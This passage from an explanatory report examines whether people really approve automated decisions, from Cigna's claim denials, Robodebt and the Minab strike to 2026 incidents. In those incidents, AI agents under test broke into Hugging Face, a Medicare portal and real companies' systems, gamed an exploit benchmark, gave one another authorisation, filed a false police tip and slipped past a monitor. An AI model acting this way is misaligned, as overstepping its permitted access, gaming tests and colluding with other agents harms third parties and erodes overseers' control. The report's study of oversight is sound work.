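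The loss of understanding is even harder to measure. Reviewing code is one way engineers learn how their colleagues' parts of a system work. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by practitioners to develop a theory of what happens when engineers review less. In their account, a large increase in code leads to shallower reviews, so fewer people understand the software. That makes later reviews harder to do well, which reduces understanding further. One practitioner said that nobody owns code whose logic no human has deeply reviewed.

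Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources include many enthusiasts and vendors, and AI may have written some of the posts. The experimental evidence is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. But in a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who took over code written with AI help had no more trouble changing it than others did.

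Some researchers at the leading AI companies already say they have stopped reading much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI's Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose audits in which engineers must explain their work without AI assistance.

Adams and colleagues think RADAR's trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is favourable for now, because the changes it handles differ from those people typically review. They warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more of Meta's code.

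## Does a person judge each case in automated decisions about people?

A team can often revert a bad code change before anyone outside notices, but when software makes decisions about people, a refused claim, debt notice or rejected job application affects someone at once. A person has usually approved something in the process, but often it was a rule or a long list of cases rather than each case individually. At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many people received debt notices that no official had checked.

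### Where a person signs

Suppose a city pays a heating allowance to low-income households and gets 200,000 applications a year. Officials adopt a program that looks up each household's income in the tax records, compares it with a limit and writes the decision letter. They decide once to deploy the program, and it then produces 200,000 decisions a year. If the rule is wrong for 2% of households, 4,000 get a wrong decision every year.

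The city could ask a person to sign at any of four places:

| What the person signs | What they look at | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The criteria, and perhaps a forecast of their effects | Households that the rule fits badly |
| The batch | A list of cases that the program has already decided | The same households, unless the person opens their files |
| The exception | Cases that the program flags or that applicants contest | Errors in cases that look routine |
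| The single case | One household's file | Errors in the records themselves |

Only the last of these is approval of a decision in an individual case. Reviewing the rule carefully before approving it can still prevent a lot of harm, much as a well-chosen permission setting does for a coding agent.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that software flags a claim when the diagnosis isn't listed for the test or treatment, and a company doctor then signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty denials.

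People did deliberate over the list. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to it. Until then, the company had paid every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". It added the test, and that one decision led to far more denials than any doctor could have considered individually.

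At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors. Processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the denied bills.

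The time per case also limits how good a check the doctors could have been. If a reviewer spends an average of *t* seconds on a case, and needs at least *m* seconds to open a file and read the relevant part, the share of files the reviewer can have read is at most

$$\frac{t}{m}$$

With *t* at 1.2 seconds and *m* at one minute, that share is 2%. Unless the doctors had some way to guess which files to open, they couldn't have caught much more than 2% of the wrong denials that only the file would reveal. If the reported times are right, their approval was therefore almost certainly nominal.

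Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The company says it built PxDx to pay routine claims faster, and repeated that defence in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. It also points out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays but doesn't stop the care.

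More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

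Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge let part of the suit proceed but dismissed claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, who were allowed to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, and neither case has settled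 whether PxDx was lawful.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows what can happen when people approve a rule but not each decision made under it, although it is older and used no AI in today's sense. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used it to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on welfare. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

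Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She seems to have hidden income, so the program calculates a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the person who got the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The welfare department went from starting about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week.

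In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

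The lawyers' warning came before the scheme began, so the officials deciding on the rule had the information they needed to refuse it. Nobody handling a single debt notice was likely to have that information. The officials' review of the rule could have been an effective check, but they went ahead with the scheme anyway.

### A job rejection at 1:50 a.m.

In hiring, outsiders often can't tell whether a person looked at an application. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, saying that employers using its recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. the same night.

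A recruiter probably didn't read his application in those 55 minutes, but the timing doesn't show what rejected him. An employer can set a screening question, such as whether the applicant has a particular licence, and have the software reject everyone who answers no. In that case a person chose the rule and might easily defend it. If a model instead scored his application against those of earlier employees, perhaps nobody ever stated the rule.

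Workday denies the claims and says employers control their own hiring decisions. In May 2025, the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious recent case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also proposed which unit should strike a target and how.

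On that first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Experts commissioned by the UN's Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Pentagon hadn't published its own inquiry by 26 November.

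Accounts of the inquiry mostly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which ran the war. Drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that some analysts had noticed the school's new walls and playground, but nobody added this to the main targeting database.

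The role of AI is disputed. Chennamkulath relays officials' accounts of rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blame the people who compiled the target list. They say the military had probably chosen the base as a target long before the war, and that AI might well have caught the error by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Both accounts could be right, since Maven may have recommended the site because it was listed in a database that people maintained.

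It is also unclear who approved this strike and what they saw. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion about an unpublished inquiry. Albergotti writes that people usually check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but he doesn't establish that anyone checked the school this way.

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds. This is the average gap between targets for the whole campaign, so it isn't comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which is the time a doctor spent per case. If 100 teams had worked in parallel throughout the day, each could have spent 144 minutes on every target. Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets.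 That may be true, but the number of strikes isn't enough to establish it.

In Minab, a reviewer who saw a record calling the school a military building had little reason to refuse the strike. Reading the same record for an hour wouldn't have helped, so lack of time may not have been the main problem. The reviewer needed a second source, such as a recent satellite image to compare with an old one.

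### What the law requires of the person

European law has the most developed rules on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

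The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee press a button. Guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities rules out the crudest version of this by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed fifty denials in ten seconds without seeing the patients' files would clearly fail this test, so those denials would count as fully automated under Article 22.

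The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The process therefore still falls under Article 22 when a loan officer has seconds per case and follows the score.

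The judgment leaves open how to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. But as with permission prompts, careful and careless officers can both have high rates of agreement, so a regulator would learn more by planting some wrong scores and seeing whether officers catch them.

The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum time per case, though ministers can make more detailed rules. A review lasting only seconds would probably not count as meaningful involvement,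 at least where the case requires judgement.

An organisation that doesn't have a person judge each case faces milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. It can generally keep making decisions automatically unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. In practice, this means a human checks the decision only after it is made, and only for those who ask.

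Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to judge each case, and it sets no minimum time for doing so. An employer whose exhausted recruiter spends seconds on each case might formally satisfy much of it by having a well-designed override button, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively that quickly.

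These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even then, the Act would leave out much of what this section describes. It excludes military systems, and its entry on health insurance covers pricing and risk assessment, so it doesn't clearly cover claims handling. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs. Robodebt's averaging and Cigna's list followed rules that people had written in full, so they might not qualify as AI systems.

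These European laws don't apply to Cigna's American business. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if doctors were truly rubber-stamping the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with the state's law.

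### Consistency, speed and the chance to appeal

Supporters of such systems have a reasonable case. A rule treats identical claims identically, whereas two doctors may disagree about them. Automation can also pay valid claims immediately, which Cigna says is the purpose of PxDx. Muney argues that refusing unneeded care lowers costs for everyone and can protect patients from harmful treatment. PxDx also did not always replace careful human review, since Cigna had previously paid for the nerve test without any review.

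If the last argument is right, the change may have removed little human judgement, but it did shift the cost of mistakes from Cigna to patients. Cigna bore the cost of unnecessary tests when it paid automatically, but once it denied automatically, patients with valid claims had to pay or fight the denial. Consistency also has a drawback. Careless officials would have made scattered mistakes about Robodebt's victims, while the averaging rule repeated a single mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

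Automation may also change how often organisations refuse requests. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a US Senate committee report that found claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. But the increase doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong, and some may have prevented wasteful spending.

A quick first decision does less damage if people can easily appeal a wrong one and win. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals for 300,000 denials. Even if every appeal succeeded, 285,000 denials would stand without anyone having judged them on the patient's records.

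Broader figures suggest that appeals are rare but often succeed. KFF, a health-policy research group, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals to authorise care in advance, and the plans fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those. The plans therefore reversed roughly one in ten of all their refusals.

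This doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a doctor may win by sending a document that was missing the first time. The figures also combine automated refusals with ones a person considered properly. Still, it would be surprising if nearly all mistaken refusals were among the 12% that people appealed.

Robodebt shows another limit of appeals, which is that they can correct one case without changing the rule behind it. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few other recipients could learn of it, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years.

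People killed in an air strike can't appeal, so the military can only correct its rules for the next strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which had included deeper planning before attacks and real-time mapping of where civilians were. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence. These changes could plausibly catch another error of this kind, since satellite images had shown the school's playground for years.

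## Has AI done harm that no person approved?

Officials approved the rule behind Robodebt, and doctors signed Cigna's denials, so in both cases a person had approved something close to the harm. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and a government agency without anyone's approval. Most of the best-documented cases happened while developers were training or testing the agents.

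Starting a test is still a deployment decision, but companies usually judge whether a model is safe for outsiders when they decide to release it. The harm in these cases didn't depend on a decision to release a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did the most damage.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and had tried to keep them off the internet.

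According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Along the way, they used the account of a second company's customer and took over an application run by a third company's customer.

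The agents were looking for answers to their test. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online about a stricter marking scheme, but OpenAI wasn't using it, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

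People at OpenAI made several decisions that could have changed what happened:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled the problems in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
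- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The decision of 27 June came closest to an approval, because staff had evidence of misbehaviour and let the run continue. But they were judging the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's network, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff may have been unsure of their authority.

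Stopping the run in June might only have delayed the attack, since the agents found another route within days when OpenAI cut off their access on 5 July. The decision on 7 July about whether to restart the tests was probably the better opportunity to prevent the harm, but the people making it would have needed to know what the agents had been telling one another.

During the attack, agents also gave one another permission that no person had given. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI now describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

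Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, because of an alert about a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own network.

Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the eventual detection, so the public account of both comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

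OpenAI's investigation also found rare cases of such messages outside this attack, during training. Agents that were supposed to work alone left notes in an external system, and other agents found the notes and replied. Nobody had approved that use of the systems either. OpenAI thinks the behavior carried over from training in which agents were meant to work together.

### A research task and the Medicare portal

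OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to attack something, but the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June had an ordinary research task.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

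OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reported that the company had named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June.

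People set the task and chose to run the agent without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. A request to research medical spending is as harmless as the shop developer's request to fix the double tax. As in the shop, a person would have had the chance to refuse the harm only if asked to approve the particular actions.

The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

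83 days passed between the break-in and the first warning to the victim, and at least 29 of them came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Faster detection could have shortened the delay by about two thirds at most, because the rest depended on how quickly people passed on what they already knew.

### Anthropic's tests against invented companies

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

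The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left Claude with access without either company knowing.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic said this incident had the most serious impact of the three, and later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

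Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database, although it had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

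An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, and the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

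In each of these tests, people had ordered an attack only on an invented company. Nobody had considered attacking the real companies. The internet connection that made attacking them possible was an accident, so nobody had approved it. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person took a turn between the model's actions.

Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward finishing the task and that they were reckless about the harm. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that the real systems were part of a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make the systems look more clearly real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

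Opus 4.7 was more responsive to what people had authorised. It had correctly recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. None of the original instructions had stated which systems were off limits, though doing so seems to have been an easy precaution.

### A false murder tip and a test with the internet switched on

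Claude Haiku 4.5 caused harm in Philadelphia without hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had the model make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude filled in a form there indicating it might have information about one of the cases. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission.

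Of these choices, the decision to let a model make up and perform tasks on random pages perhaps came closest to approval of the harmful act. At least one page was likely to have a form, and someone could have foreseen that the model might submit false information. But no person chose the police site or read the tip before Claude sent it.

The tip was marked as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), so the direct damage was probably slight. The police still objected that such cases involve grieving families and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude submitted the form.

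In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, with its cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute says that no harm resulted.

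That makes it the clearest case of people knowingly accepting the relevant risk. The testers chose to let an unguarded model use the live internet, much as someone at the shop gave the coding agent a password that opened the live database. They approved the access, but not an attack on that project or its maintainer.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems within days. But in Anthropic's first three incidents, neither of the two organisations the company had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The earliest of the three happened in April, so Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find it. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

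Anthropic already had the evidence in these cases. The transcripts contained Claude's commands and its written reasoning, including passages where it considered whether its targets were real. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had mostly run automated reviews afterward on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Better records might shorten such delays, but these transcripts went unread until an incident at another company prompted Anthropic to search them.

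A person who reads a transcript three months later can no longer stop the actions it records. They can still warn the victim, change leaked passwords and fix the test, but these remedies lose value with time because a victim who hasn't noticed the break-in keeps using the exposed credentials.

### Incidents in ordinary use

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, as of June 2026, in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It predates the July incidents. In 25 of the cases, the agent both went beyond its task and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

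Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and two come from companies that asked not to be named. The remaining 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. This is some evidence that agents also act against people's wishes outside tests, although the public descriptions often contain little detail.

The collection is a poor guide to how often unapproved harm occurs. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Twenty-one of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than other companies. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the cases' severity, and seven of the cases came from the report on that model.

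Its definition also includes deliberate cheating that hurt nobody, but excludes harmful mistakes. It wouldn't cover the shop's agent, which erased the orders because it had the wrong database. The flagged Claude Code sessions and the reports about agents' handling of files, both described earlier, provide better evidence on such accidents. In many of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking permission, so they had made a deployment decision but hadn't approved the harmful action.

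### The people behind the tests

Human choices contributed to every one of these incidents. People designed the tests, set the tasks, made the configuration errors and, in most of the test cases, deliberately ran the models with fewer safeguards. They did this because the hacking tests were meant to measure what a model can do, which safeguards can hide. Anthropic concedes that running models this way is safe only when the test environment is properly contained. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could fairly conclude that careless people caused the harm.

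That conclusion shows only that people were among the causes. Anthropic's staff couldn't have refused an internet connection they didn't know about, and nobody who approved a question about medical spending could have foreseen from it an attack on a government portal. OpenAI's on-call staff in June and the UK testers had more information. It is harder to say whether choosing to run a risky test can count as a check, but nobody in any of these cases saw the harmful act beforehand and consented to it.

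The companies' follow-up tests support Huang's view that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them.

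These results probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work, because both companies knew by then what they were looking for. Even so, one of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Most of the proposed protections are also automatic. They would have stopped the agents without anyone approving or refusing a particular action, so they support better engineering more than reliance on human decisions.

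When monitoring alerts a person, that person still has to act. The 27 June alert reached OpenAI's staff, but the run continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How serious and how common?

Most of the known harm was modest. Nobody appears to have been hurt, OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, and the murder tip led to nothing. Minab and Robodebt did far more damage, and people had approved at least part of what went wrong in Robodebt. Lack of human approval is therefore a bad measure of a harm's severity.

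Hugging Face is the main exception. The agents held credentials for its cloud accounts, messaging and code, which would have let them do much more damage than they did. They were trying to solve a test, so they mostly took things that might help with it. This narrow aim partly limited the damage, but it is less reassuring than a limit people had set.

The rate of break-ins is hard to estimate from these cases. Six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43, so even a rare failure would happen often at the scale on which companies test models. The wider search found seven in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from work where a break-in was never likely.

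Disclosed incidents also overrepresent some situations and miss others. Tests that tell a model without safeguards to hack something are much more likely to cause a break-in than ordinary office work, so their break-in rates can't be applied to released products. But Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking, and most of the victims it contacted hadn't noticed them. Companies that haven't searched their records could easily have undiscovered incidents.

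### Decisions, harms and delays

| Incident in 2026 | What people had decided | Did that cover the harmful act? | Who bore the harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | To run hacking tests with reduced safeguards, let a run continue in June and restart tests in July | No | Hugging Face, some of its users and customers of two other companies | Hugging Face disclosed it 5 days after the break-in began; OpenAI linked it to its agents after 9 |
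| Medicare portal, June | To have an agent research medical spending | No | Services Australia | Up to 54 days until OpenAI documented it; 83 until it sent a warning |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | To have Claude attack fictional targets | It covered attacking, but not real targets | Three organisations, and others that installed the malicious package | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
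| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | The same | The same | Third parties that Anthropic hasn't named | At least 6 months |
| Philadelphia murder tip, July | To have Claude make up and perform tasks on random webpages | Only in general terms | Philadelphia police | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, July | To give an unguarded model internet access | It covered the access, but not the attack | A software project's maintainer, though the institute reports no harm | The institute reported it on 4 August |

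## Is an earlier human choice enough to count as a check?

People had made some decision before each of those incidents, though nobody approved the harmful act. An earlier decision can be a real check. For example, a rule keeping the shop's agent out of the live database would have been one. But an earlier decision is a check only if the person making it could foresee that kind of harm, could realistically say no, and could change the decision before the damage grew.

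### The case that somebody always chose

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, responds to fears that machines will take over by saying that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs". The 2026 incidents make this argument look weak, since nobody gave an agent the task of breaking into a Medicare portal. The argument is stronger if it includes human decisions beyond the choice of task. Somebody gave the agent its permissions, kept or changed the default settings, and decided that no person would review its actions before they took effect, which usually saves time or money.

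Defenders of this view can also argue that talk of autonomy hides these choices. When a parked truck rolls downhill, people ask who left the brake off rather than calling the truck rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Archer's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) also rejects the word but accepts that the systems pose risks.

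*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), first published in July in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, is about what happens when organisations put agents to work before the law is ready. Medsker and Virmani point out that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents. It would be hard to blame the agents for the lack of accountability, because people connected them to live systems before settling who would answer for the results. Medsker and Virmani also observe that nobody can simply take back a wrong output. The earlier choice to connect the agents therefore matters more, and people may get only one chance to make it well.

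All of this is a good reason to look for the people involved after something goes wrong, but much less reason to think they could have prevented it. Anthropic's staff, for example, didn't know about the internet connection.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for relying on earlier choices. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out the tool view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

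They don't claim that people can approve everything AI does. They argue that requiring approval for every action gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor that skips approval wins. The experiments on permission prompts mostly support the prediction that approvers become rubber stamps.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on limiting an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can still decide how much access a system gets, monitor what it does, and step in when something looks wrong.

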